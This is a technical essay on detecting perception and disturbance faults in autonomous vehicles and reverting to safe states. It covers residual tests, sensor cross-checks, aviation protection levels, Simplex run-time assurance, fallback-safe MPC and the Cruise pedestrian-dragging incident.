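A residual test repeats in flight the subtraction that engineers use to record the disturbance. The drone's estimate of its displacement is $\hat y = y + e$, and its controller commands a velocity of $-2\hat y$. Subtracting this command from the rate at which the estimate actually changes gives the residual:

$$r = \dot{\hat y} + 2\hat y = w + \dot e$$

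The residual contains the whole drift $w$, but only the rate of change of the camera error $e$. A gust that adds 0.6 m/s of drift produces a residual of 0.6 m/s, twice the limit. A constant camera error, however large, adds nothing to the residual.

Suppose changing light makes the camera error grow by 5 cm per second, so that the estimate increasingly overstates the drone's distance from the wall. In still air the residual is 0.05 m/s, well within the limit. The controller follows the drifting estimate, and the drone hits the wall after 16.5 seconds, even though its logged position is never more than 2.5 cm off its line.

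The test also cannot distinguish a residual of, say, 0.5 m/s caused by a gust from one caused by a camera error changing at that rate. The drone should keep correcting its position in a gust, but those corrections are dangerous if the camera is at fault.

The alarm threshold has to be above 0.3 m/s because the measured velocity is noisy. Two position estimates taken 0.1 s apart, each with up to 0.02 m of sensor noise, can give a velocity that is wrong by 0.4 m/s, which is more than the 0.3 m/s limit. Measuring over one second reduces this error to 0.04 m/s but delays the alarm. An inertial sensor avoids some of the delay by measuring acceleration directly.

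### A drone that tests its own disturbance model

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built an early monitor that can react before the disturbance exceeds its bound. Their drone learned to fly by trial and error. A worst-case calculation like FaSTrack's gave the set of states from which a safety controller could avoid the floor and ceiling under any disturbance within the bound. The learning controller could act freely inside this set, and the safety controller took over at its edge.

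The bound came from a Gaussian process fitted to the residuals, with a 95% interval at each state. Recomputing the bound and the safe set can take seconds or minutes, so the drone needed a faster check between updates. Each new residual changes the Gaussian process's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ at the current state, while the bound stays at its old limits $d_-$ and $d_+$. The probability that the disturbance is still inside the bound is then

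$$\lambda = F\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\lambda$ falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over until it recovers.

The wall drone's limits are ±0.30 m/s. With a mean drift of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, $\lambda$ is about 95%. If new readings move the mean to 0.25 m/s and the standard deviation stays the same, $\lambda$ drops to 63%, although the mean is still within the limits. A threshold of 80% would trigger the alarm once the mean reached about 0.17 m/s. Raising the threshold towards 95% gives earlier warnings but interrupts the flight for smaller deviations.

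The check covers only the drone's current state. Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger version that calculates the probability that the bound holds everywhere along a boundary the drone would have to cross to become unsafe. The numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 points at once, so the team flew the drone with the simpler check.

In one experiment, a drone had to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. It started with a conservative disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and replaced it with a learned one after 10 seconds of data. The learned bound was too narrow. The measured disturbance soon came close to it, and the safety controller intervened several times to keep the drone away from the ground. A new model based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set whose size was between those from the first two bounds, and low confidence in the model caused no further interventions.

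In another experiment, the team switched on a fan near the floor while a drone followed a slow up-and-down path. The drone struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. The fan suited the method because it kept blowing in the same place, unlike a gust. Here too, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so neither experiment tests the check with a faulty estimate.

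### Cross-checking independent sensors

To detect a steady camera error, the drone needs another measurement of the same distance. Suppose it carries a range finder that measures the distance to the wall to within 0.05 m. When both sensors are within their limits, they disagree by at most 0.20 m, so a larger disagreement triggers an alarm because at least one sensor must be outside its limits. A camera error above 0.25 m always triggers the alarm, because the range finder's error can hide at most 0.05 m of it. With an undetected camera error of 0.25 m, the bound on tracking error is 0.40 m, which is half the clearance.

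When two sensors disagree, their readings alone do not show which is wrong. Satellite navigation has the same problem, and the US government's *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) describes how receivers handle it. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. Four measurements generally fit some position exactly even if one is faulty, so the receiver cannot detect the fault. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect that the measurements are inconsistent, and a sixth lets it identify the faulty satellite and exclude it.

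A cross-check misses faults that affect both sensors. For example, the window that confuses the camera may also let a laser range finder's beam through. An inertial sensor is unaffected by light, but it cannot track position for long. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in its measured acceleration becomes a position error of nearly 7 m after 16.5 seconds. An inertial sensor could therefore reveal a sudden jump in the camera's estimate, but not the slow drift that carried the drone into the wall.

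### Unfamiliar images and the trusted domain

A monitor can also check whether current conditions resemble the training data, without measuring any error. One way is to train several copies of the perception network from different random starting points and score each image by how much their estimates differ. The copies tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores can flag unreliable outputs but do not guarantee safety. Copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, such as confusing two identical windows. A camera knocked slightly out of alignment still produces ordinary-looking images, so the score may stay low even though the position estimate is wrong. A new poster on the wall, however, may raise the score without affecting the position estimate.

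A score is of little use unless the rest of the vehicle's software responds to it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a perception module report an "unknown" or degraded status when its uncertainty is too high or its operating assumptions fail. This gives the controller an explicit signal to act on, instead of a number that looks like any other estimate.

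The trusted-domain check compares the vehicle's state and command, and the wind if the vehicle can estimate it, with the recorded data. It has to use the estimated state, so if the wall drone is in front of the window at the 20 m mark but its estimate places it at 14 m, the check uses 14 m and passes.

The table shows how the four monitors respond to faults on the wall drone, assuming the trusted domain covers the first 15 m of the wall.

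| Fault | Residual test | Range finder | Image score | Trusted domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gust adds 0.6 m/s of drift | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it without a wind estimate |
| Camera error jumps to 1.0 m | Detects it for a moment | Detects it | Depends on the image | Detects it for a moment |
| Camera error grows slowly to 1.0 m | Misses it | Detects it | Depends on the image | Misses it |
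| Drone flies slowly past the window | Misses it | May miss it | May miss it | Detects it if the position along the wall is right |

The image score may miss the window because the training set includes pictures of it, even though the network's estimate is poor there.

### A verifiable check beside learned perception

A cross-check is more convincing if an engineer can prove when the second sensor works. Bansal and colleagues build on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable component monitors a complex one and takes over when necessary. In their simulations, a learned network drives a car while a conventional program looks for obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ that is at least $kx + b$ high, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The designers use this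 formula to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time.

An earlier version, Perception Simplex, stopped the car whenever the lidar program detected a critical obstacle that the network had missed. The car often stopped unnecessarily because the program could not determine which lane an obstacle was in. The new version also uses the network's lane estimates. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles farther away.

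Safety standards normally prohibit a safety check from using unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that a new check that uses them keeps the original check's guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. The guarantee covers a failure of obstacle detection alone. If lane detection also fails, the new check is riskier than the original. For example, suppose each faulty output has a 50% chance of causing a fault in any component that uses it. When both functions fail, the probability of a faulty final driving decision is 75% without a safety check, 50% with the original check and 62.5% with the new one.

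This definition of independence allows errors to have a common cause. The same network produces the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and lidar, so glare could spoil both at once.

To test the check, the team recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if it had not detected the obstacle. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs without a safety check and in none with either the earlier or the new version of the check. With the obstacle in a neighboring lane, the car never crashed, but it completed the route in only 1 of 10 runs with the earlier version, compared with 7 of 10 with the new one. In a separate simulator, the safety check sent the obstacle's position to a planner before making an emergency stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs because the planner often had it change lanes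 early enough.

The tests show that the new version avoids many unnecessary stops. They do not measure how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, because the team assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. The lidar program also detects only whether an obstacle exists, not where the car is on its route. That would still be useful for the wall drone, since contact depends on the drone's distance to the wall, not its position along it.

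### Protection levels in aviation

The aviation industry has monitored position errors during operation for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular AC 90-105A (2016) divides an aircraft's total system error into three parts. Path definition error, the difference between the intended path and the one stored in the navigation system, is small enough to ignore. Flight technical error is the distance between the indicated position and the path, which corresponds to the wall drone's perceived error. Navigation system error is the same as the estimation error.

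For the standards called Required Navigation Performance (RNP), the circular leaves pilots to monitor flight technical error on a display. They cannot see the navigation system error, so the circular requires an algorithm that monitors it and alerts them. RNAV 1, the standard with the 95% limit of 1 nautical mile, does not require such an algorithm.

Cramer (2009), in *On-Board Performance Monitoring and Alerting (OPMA)*, gives the corresponding limits in the RNP standard, which restricts both missed violations and interruptions. The probability that an aircraft strays by more than twice its RNP value without an alert must be below one in 100,000 per flight hour. The probability that it loses RNP capability with an alert must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour.

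Under the satellite standard, an aircraft can bound an error that it cannot measure. WAAS has 38 ground stations at precisely surveyed positions, so it can compare satellite measurements with the true values. It broadcasts corrections, along with bounds on the errors that remain. The aircraft's receiver uses these to calculate a protection level, the distance from its calculated position within which the true position should lie.

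The alert limit is the largest protection level that an operation permits. If the protection level exceeds it, the receiver warns the pilot that the operation is no longer available. The time to alert is the longest delay allowed between the navigation system going out of tolerance and the warning. En route, the horizontal alert limit is 2 nautical miles and the time to alert is 15 seconds. For a satellite-guided approach with vertical guidance, the alert limits are 40 m horizontally and 35 or 50 m vertically, and the time to alert is 6.2 seconds.

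The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, not with the actual error, so it cannot detect when the true position lies outside the protection level, just as the wall drone cannot detect a steady camera error. The *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* calls this hazardously misleading information if it lasts longer than the time to alert. The standard allows a probability of such an event of at most two in ten million per approach, and relies on the ground system to keep the bounds large enough. The margins are generous, as the system's vertical error was within 1.6 m for 95% of the time, and the largest observed error was below 12 m when the vertical protection level was under 50 m.

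The wall drone has no ground stations, but its operator could run the perception network on a second camera, mounted on a tripod at a measured position. If a change in the light makes the network's estimate wrong for that camera, the drone's estimate may be wrong too. This would detect only errors caused by the surroundings the two cameras share, not those caused by a dirty lens on the drone.

### Less than half a second beside the wall

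For the wall drone, the protection level is 0.15 m. Wind can add as much as 0.15 m to the tracking error, so the alert limit with no extra margin is 0.65 m, the largest estimation error the drone can tolerate before contact becomes possible.

The time available depends on how far the error exceeds this limit. Suppose the drone is already 0.30 m off its line, with the wind pushing it towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, when the estimation error jumps to 1.0 m in the dangerous direction. The bound on tracking error then grows towards 1.15 m:

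$$|y(t)| \le 1.15 - 0.85\,\exp(-2t)$$

It passes 0.8 m after 0.44 seconds, so detection and response must both happen within that time. An error of 0.7 m would leave 1.2 seconds, and an error of 2.0 m only 0.16 seconds. An alert after 6.2 seconds is acceptable for WAAS partly because its receivers smooth their measurements over 100 seconds, so a fault appears as a gradual bias. The wall drone, by contrast, acts on each new estimate immediately.

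With ten checks per second, the first check after the jump may come 0.1 seconds later. By then the drone can be 0.45 m off its line, which leaves 0.35 m for stopping. If the monitor requires three matching checks, the drone can be 0.68 m off its line and moving towards the wall at 0.93 m/s. To stop in the remaining 0.12 m, it would have to tilt about 21° away from the wall instantly. A real drone would neither speed up towards the wall nor brake instantly, but it would still have little time to stop.

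The evidence of the jump may also disappear before the third check. While both limits hold, the perceived error cannot exceed 0.45 m. The jump raises it to 0.70 m, but the controller immediately steers to reduce it, and it falls back below 0.45 m after 0.17 seconds. The log then looks normal, although the drone is 0.55 m off its line. The evidence is even briefer in the residual test, where the jump affects only one reading. A monitor that relies on either signal therefore has to act on one abnormal reading, whereas the difference between the range finder and camera readings persists.

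### The cost of false alarms

Acting on a single reading makes false alarms more frequent. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the monitor runs ten times a second, a false alarm occurs about every ten seconds, or about 120 times on a 20-minute flight. If each one triggered the fallback controller, the drone could hardly complete an inspection.

Waiting for several abnormal readings in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the readings were independent, because neighboring readings are related. With independent readings, a rule of two in a row would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and a rule of three about every 28 hours. But a harmless disagreement that lasts half a second affects five checks, so a rule of three would still raise a false alarm, 0.2 seconds later than a rule that needs only one abnormal reading.

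Raising the threshold is often better for the wall drone, because it has more distance to spare than time. Suppose that in normal operation the difference between the camera and range finder readings is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Allowing a 1% false alarm rate per check gives a threshold of 0.13 m. Limiting false alarms to 1% of 20-minute flights requires a rate below one in a million per check, but this raises the threshold only to about 0.25 m. The higher threshold could miss an extra 0.12 m of camera error, which is small compared with the 0.50 m of clearance left outside the tube.

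That calculation relies on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, which real sensor errors may not follow. An engineer can instead use conformal prediction, setting the threshold to the largest disagreement recorded on 99 fault-free flights. A new fault-free flight then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, if there is no distribution shift. For flights of 20 minutes, this is up to 0.03 false alarms per hour, about 300 times the rate of alerted losses that Cramer gives for RNP. If false alarms and true violations each occur on 1% of flights, and the monitor detects every violation, about half of its alarms will be false.

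## Reverting to a safe state

After an alarm, the vehicle needs a safer option than continuing. About half of the wall drone's alarms could be false, so the response also has to be harmless when nothing is wrong. Engineers usually look for a safe state, which the vehicle can reach and hold with whatever still works. Which states qualify depends on the vehicle, its surroundings and the fault.

### Reaching a safe state and holding it

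The wall drone needs its camera to hover in one place, so hovering is not a safe state when it has no position estimate. It can still stay level and keep leaning into the average wind, but the remaining drift carries it sideways at up to 0.3 m/s. From the edge of its tube, 0.50 m from the wall, it could hit the wall in 1.7 seconds.

The drone can land instead. Suppose it flies away from the wall at 1 m/s for five seconds, then descends from a height of 10 m at 1 m/s. With up to 0.3 m/s of drift in either direction, it touches down between 0.5 and 9.5 m farther from the wall than it started. If that strip of ground is free of people, cars and trees, the drone is safe once it stands there with its motors off. It can land without the camera, but it needs a reliable way to detect the ground.

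A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, because its wings produce lift only while it moves. The closest it can come is to fly in a circle. At 20 m/s with a 30° bank, the circle has a radius of about 70 m, and the aircraft can fly it using only its attitude and airspeed sensors. But the circle moves with the air, so a 5 m/s wind carries it 300 m every minute. To circle over one spot, the aircraft also needs to know its position. Even then it can circle only until its fuel runs out, so it still needs a landing site within reach.

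Some winged aircraft can also land vertically. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, Amazon's MK30 delivery drone cruises on its wings at up to 73 mph (117 km/h). If it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, it switches to vertical flight and searches for a clear place to land. It searches with its onboard perception system, so this fallback helps little if that system has failed.

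A car can stop almost anywhere and stay there indefinitely, but if it stops in a motorway lane, the traffic behind may hit it. Braking from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² also takes five seconds and 75 m. If the car can no longer see the lane markings and its heading is wrong by 1°, it moves 1.3 m sideways over that distance. That is enough to cross a lane marking, because a 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.6 m lane has only 0.9 m to spare on each side. Pulling over to the shoulder would get the car away from the traffic, but only if it can still find the shoulder.

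The industry calls the stopped state that an automated car reverts to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading. The definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the lowest-risk option.

If a drone loses vision above a busy road, landing straight down is dangerous, and the drone may be unable to find the roadside. Whether it can reach a safe state therefore depends on where it was when its vision failed. The planner has to account for this before the drone starts to cross.

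### Handing over while recovery is still possible

The switch to a fallback is usually organized using the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In its original form, a decision module switches between a learned controller that normally steers and a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. The lidar check by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, applies the idea to perception.

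Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the vehicle to a safe state without hitting anything. Before each command from the learned controller takes effect, the decision module predicts the state that would follow. If that state is in $R$, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in $R$ and recovery is still guaranteed.

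Suppose the wall drone's fallback controller uses the range finder, which is accurate to 0.05 m, and can brake at 2 m/s² even against the wind. The decision module runs every 0.1 s. If the drone is moving towards the wall at speed $v$, the learned controller may keep control only while

$$y + 0.05 + 0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2} \le 0.8$$

The terms after $y$ are the range finder's error, the distance covered before the next check and the braking distance. At 1 m/s the fallback has to take over when the drone is 0.40 m off its line, but at 0.5 m/s it can wait until 0.64 m. A limit on displacement alone would trigger the switch too late for a fast drone or too early for a slow one. A drone that stays inside its 0.30 m tube at no more than 1 m/s never triggers the switch.

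For most vehicles, engineers can only approximate $R$. An approximation that is too large may make the handover come too late, and one that is too small makes the fallback interrupt flights that were in no danger.

The fallback controller should also have a different design from the learned one. *GURU* notes that the main concern about shared failures in digital control systems for nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defense is to use different designs.

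Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to use it to bound the behavior of aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify by conventional means. With this approach, engineers do most of the verification on the monitor, the switch and the fallback instead of the learned controller. None of the three is trivial to verify, but all can be much simpler than a neural network.

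*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) compares Simplex with two alternatives to a complete handover. A safety filter, as described earlier, only adjusts the command, but it may have to solve a difficult optimization problem at every step. Blending uses a weighted average of the learned and fallback commands, with more weight on the fallback as danger approaches. This avoids abrupt changes, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

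A handover that keeps the vehicle safe can still ruin its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car whose planner sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up too much of its travel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety never detected these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of 108 runs, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still achievable raised this to 73%. Another monitor checked the mission rules only in the current state. It triggered the fallback about 30 times per run but did not raise the success rate above 44%, because it often acted after the mission had become hard to save.

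### Handing control back

If the problem was brief, the learned controller can resume. But suppose the wall drone's fallback takes over at 0.40 m and returns control at 0.39 m. A learned controller that is still faulty would push the drone out again, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the motor commands jump and wears out the hardware. It can also make the motion unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

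One remedy for rapid switching is to keep the fallback active for a minimum time. Another is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for switching to the fallback and another for switching back. The fallback might take over when the drone is 0.40 m from its line and return control only when the drone is within 0.10 m of it.

Both remedies slow the switching, but neither tests whether the fault has gone. If a shadow still causes camera errors, the drone will return to its line, hand control back to the learned controller and drift towards the wall again. The decision module should also require the camera and range finder readings to have agreed for some time before returning control. If nobody can explain the fault, it may be better to land the drone and have a person inspect it.

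### Choosing among several fallbacks

One fallback controller may recover from large errors but slowly, while another is faster but works only for smaller errors. Jäger and colleagues let the decision module choose between them. Their vehicle is a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path along a sidewalk. The fallbacks are conventional controllers that steer towards a point some distance ahead on the path, one driving at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s.

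They calculate the recoverable states for each fallback before the robot drives. They first find an ellipsoid of states around the path, inside which the fallback always shrinks the error. They then divide the other states into small cells. For each cell, they calculate everywhere the robot could go in the next 3.5 seconds and check that it stays within 1 m of the path and ends up in the ellipsoid. If the check fails, they split the cell and try again. The calculation for one controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

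The result depends on how sharply the path bends, so they repeat the calculation for different ranges of curvature. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the matching results. This gives a larger recoverable set than one that has to work on every possible bend.

The decision module lets a command from the learned controller through if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state, and it stores that fallback. If no fallback could recover after the next command, the stored one takes over, since the previous check showed that it can recover from the current state. During recovery, the module may switch to another fallback only if that one is faster. With a finite list of fallbacks, this rule prevents chattering between them.

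The learned controller resumes when the robot is well inside the ellipsoid. Jäger and colleagues argue that switching is stable there because the same measure of error shrinks under control. That argument cannot fully cover a learned controller, because nobody has proved that such a controller shrinks the error. After the learned controller resumes, the decision module protects the robot by continuing to check every command.

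In simulations that used the same equations as the calculation, the researchers reversed the robot's steering commands for three seconds. The robot stayed within 1 m of its path in all 1,000 runs of each setup. Having both fallbacks available gave the learned controller slightly more freedom. The robot was 0.44 m off its path on average when a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one was available.

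The real robot was harder to protect because its wheels slip and its motors respond late, and the calculation includes neither effect. With predictions only one control step ahead, the robot strayed more than 11 m in one test, so Jäger and colleagues made the decision module predict further ahead. The table combines their tests on circular paths of three sizes and shows how many times the robot broke the 1 m limit and how many times a fallback intervened.

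| Look-ahead | Slower fallback only | Faster fallback only | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10 in 16 | 9 in 20 | 8 in 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 in 24 | 14 in 18 | 9 in 16 |
| 0.50 s | 0 in 41 | 0 in 45 | 3 in 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 in 25 | 0 in 21 | 0 in 24 |

With a look-ahead time of 0.5 seconds, each fallback worked by itself, but choosing between them led to three violations. Jäger and colleagues attribute these to switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Choosing between fallbacks was therefore the least reliable option on the robot, although it had been the best in the idealized simulation. The look-ahead times that worked were found by trial and error, so the proof does not establish that 0.75 seconds is enough on other surfaces. Including slip and delay in the original calculation would give a firmer guarantee, which Jäger and colleagues name as future work.

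Finally, they replaced the deliberately faulty controller with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in three runs on an urban test track. The fallback intervened about once per run, for roughly a second. Because the network drove well and seldom needed the fallback, these runs provide little evidence of how the fallback would handle a serious failure.

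The decision module and the fallbacks also rely on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong, the module may treat the robot as able to recover when it is not. A vehicle that has lost its perception needs a fallback that does not depend on perception.

### Keeping a way out that needs no camera

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, design the normal controller, the fallback and the alarm together. They begin by choosing a perception error set $E$, the errors that the normal controller has to tolerate. Perception counts as reliable while

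$$\hat{x} - x \in E$$

and any error outside $E$ is a perception fault, however large it is. For the wall drone, $E$ would be all position errors up to 0.15 m. A larger set forces the drone to keep farther from obstacles in normal flight, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

When perception fails, some sensors still work. Write $g(x)$ for their readings in state $x$, and $f(x,u,w)$ for the state that follows from command $u$ and disturbance $w$. A recovery set $X_R$ is a set of safe states with a recovery policy $\pi_R$, a rule that chooses commands from those readings alone, such that

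$$f\big(x,\,\pi_R(g(x)),\,w\big) \in X_R$$

for every state $x$ in $X_R$ and every disturbance within its limit. A vehicle that enters the set can therefore stay in it indefinitely without learned perception. A landed drone with its motors off satisfies the condition, and so does a stationary aircraft on a runway with its brakes on. The hovering wall drone does not, since it drifts out of any small region.

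The vehicle also has to be able to reach the recovery set. Sinha and colleagues use model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At each step their controller makes two plans. The normal plan pursues the mission with the help of perception, and the fallback plan uses only the remaining sensors. Together they have to meet three conditions:

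- For any perception error in $E$ and any disturbance within its limit, the fallback plan keeps the vehicle safe at every step.
- The fallback plan always ends in the recovery set.
- Both plans begin with the same command.

The handover works because both plans start with the same command. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the vehicle has already completed the first step of its fallback plan and can carry out the rest without making a new plan from a faulty estimate. If there is no alarm, the controller plans again. A valid fallback plan still exists, because the vehicle could follow the rest of the old one and then remain in the recovery set. So if the vehicle has a valid fallback plan at the start, it will have one for as long as perception stays reliable.

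For the wall drone, the fallback plan could be the landing described above. Before the drone flies along each stretch of wall, the controller would widen the strip of possible landing places by 0.15 m on each side, to allow for the position error, and check that the widened strip is clear. If a parked car is in the way, the drone may fly along that stretch only if the controller can find another landing plan, such as one that takes the drone farther from the wall before it descends.

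Sinha and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Wind can make it drift at about 0.33 m/s, and its camera gives its position to within 5 cm. When the camera fails, the position estimate becomes a random value up to 10 m from zero in each direction. In the first example, the camera fails during a landing. The fallback plan flies the drone up into open air, while a controller that assumes reliable perception crashes it.

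In the second example, the drone has to cross a road 2 m wide. The recovery set consists of landed states on either side. As the drone approaches, its controller keeps a plan available to land on the near side. It slows the drone until it finds a plan that would carry it across to the far side if vision failed, then switches to that plan and crosses. In a comparison simulation, the controller flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after vision failed, and the drone came down on the road. Both examples use an alarm that detects every fault immediately, so they test only the planning.

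The calculation is exact for vehicles with linear equations of motion. For other vehicles, Sinha and colleagues approximate it by sampling disturbances, which could miss a combination that takes the vehicle out of its safe region.

### An alarm calibrated on failures

The guarantee requires an alarm by the first step at which the perception error leaves $E$. The alarm uses an anomaly score, which rises when the images look unfamiliar. The previous section set a threshold from fault-free flights, which limits false alarms. Sinha and colleagues use flights with faults instead, so their threshold limits missed alarms.

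They record runs in which an independent measurement provides the true state. In each run with a perception fault, they note the anomaly score at the first faulty step. If the wall drone's engineer has 99 such scores and accepts a 5% chance of missing a fault, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. By the ranking argument used to calibrate the other bounds, the score at a new fault has a 5% chance of falling below this threshold, and the alarm fails to sound at that step only if it does.

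The alarm runs at every step, and the extra checks before the fault can only trigger it earlier. An early alarm may be unnecessary, but it is not dangerous if the fallback is safe.

Their general guarantee, for a vehicle that starts with a valid fallback plan and no alarm, is

$$P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|A|+1} - d_{TV}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a missed fault, $|A|$ is the number of recorded faults, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between faults in the recordings and faults in operation. The last term is zero if the surroundings have the same distribution and the engineer records the data with the same controller. During the recordings, a supervisor that knows the true error triggers the fallback at the first fault, so the vehicle stays safe while the engineer collects the data.

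The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score can't distinguish faults from ordinary images. But a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faults then also sets off the alarm for most ordinary images. The method doesn't limit the rate of false alarms, so the engineer has to measure it.

The number of recorded faults also limits the guarantee. A useful alarm with a total failure probability of 5% needs at least 20 faults, and one with 1% needs at least 100. If the wall drone's camera fails on one flight in a hundred, collecting 20 failures takes about 2,000 flights. An engineer can collect them faster by deliberately flying in low sun or fog, but failures provoked this way may not resemble those in normal operation.

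### Rain on the runway

In the main test, a simulated aircraft with a camera taxied along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the center line. Sinha and colleagues had trained it on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the center line.

In 20 runs without protection, rain began after 20 seconds of clear weather. The network's estimates became much worse almost immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in every run.

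For the protected aircraft, the perception error set allowed errors of up to 7° in heading and 1.3 m in position. The fallback was to brake to a stop without vision, using a speed sensor that the simulation treated as exact. If the aircraft needs 20 m to stop and its heading is 7° off, it moves 2.4 m sideways while braking. Allowing another 1.3 m for the position error, it has to be within 2.3 m of the center line when the alarm sounds to stay inside the 6 m limit. The controller therefore has to keep the aircraft closer to the center line in normal operation than the limit alone suggests.

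The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained only on images from clear mornings, it reconstructed images of rain, snow or darkness poorly. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs with randomly chosen weather and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting they tried. False alarms, in which the aircraft stopped without a perception fault, were close to zero for failure probabilities as low as 5%.

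With an accepted failure probability of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Sinha and colleagues calculated that, without the fallback, it would have left the runway in more than 80% of the runs in which it stopped. In the rest, the stop was unnecessary, usually because a perception fault was too brief or too small to take the aircraft off the runway.

They conclude that calibrating the alarm takes orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network. This understates the data the alarm needs, because it counts 100 runs against 40,000 images, and each run contains many images for which the engineer needs the true position. Still, the 900 test runs are strong evidence that the alarm works in this simulator, and much better evidence than the handful of trials supporting most of the methods described here.

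The results depend on assumptions that a real airport might not satisfy. The disturbance has to stay within a known limit, but rain that obscures the camera's view also makes the runway slippery, so the limit on braking distance has to be based on wet conditions. The fallback sensors have to be accurate at all times, but a wheel-speed sensor reads zero when a braked wheel locks, even if the aircraft is still sliding. The calibration runs also have to include the kinds of failure that occur later, because an alarm calibrated only on rain and snow has no guaranteed detection rate for a cracked lens.

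The aircraft also remains stopped after an alarm, because the method does not allow control to return to the learned system. That prevents chattering, but a single false alarm ends the run. A stationary aircraft on a busy runway is a hazard to others, so the recovery set would have to exclude places where another aircraft might be about to land.

### Reversions that caused harm

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman uses an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what happened next. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

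After a collision, the car's safe state was either to stay where it was or to pull over out of traffic, and its software chose between them according to the type of impact. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent also found that the car had misjudged its location and did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

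The fallback therefore depended on perception when perception was least reliable. The pedestrian was too close to the car for its lidar sensors to detect her properly. A side camera captured her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

A check on the car's motion eventually stopped it. A front wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact because the trapped pedestrian was holding the car back. The software responded to the wheel slip at 5.8 seconds, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without this response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). Like the residual test described earlier, the check detected that the car was not moving as commanded without identifying the cause.

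Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car stationary in this incident. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, the car should not have moved again without approval from remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. A car stopped on a motorway may have to move, but the Cruise car had already stopped somewhere it could stay without perception, which it needed to move safely.

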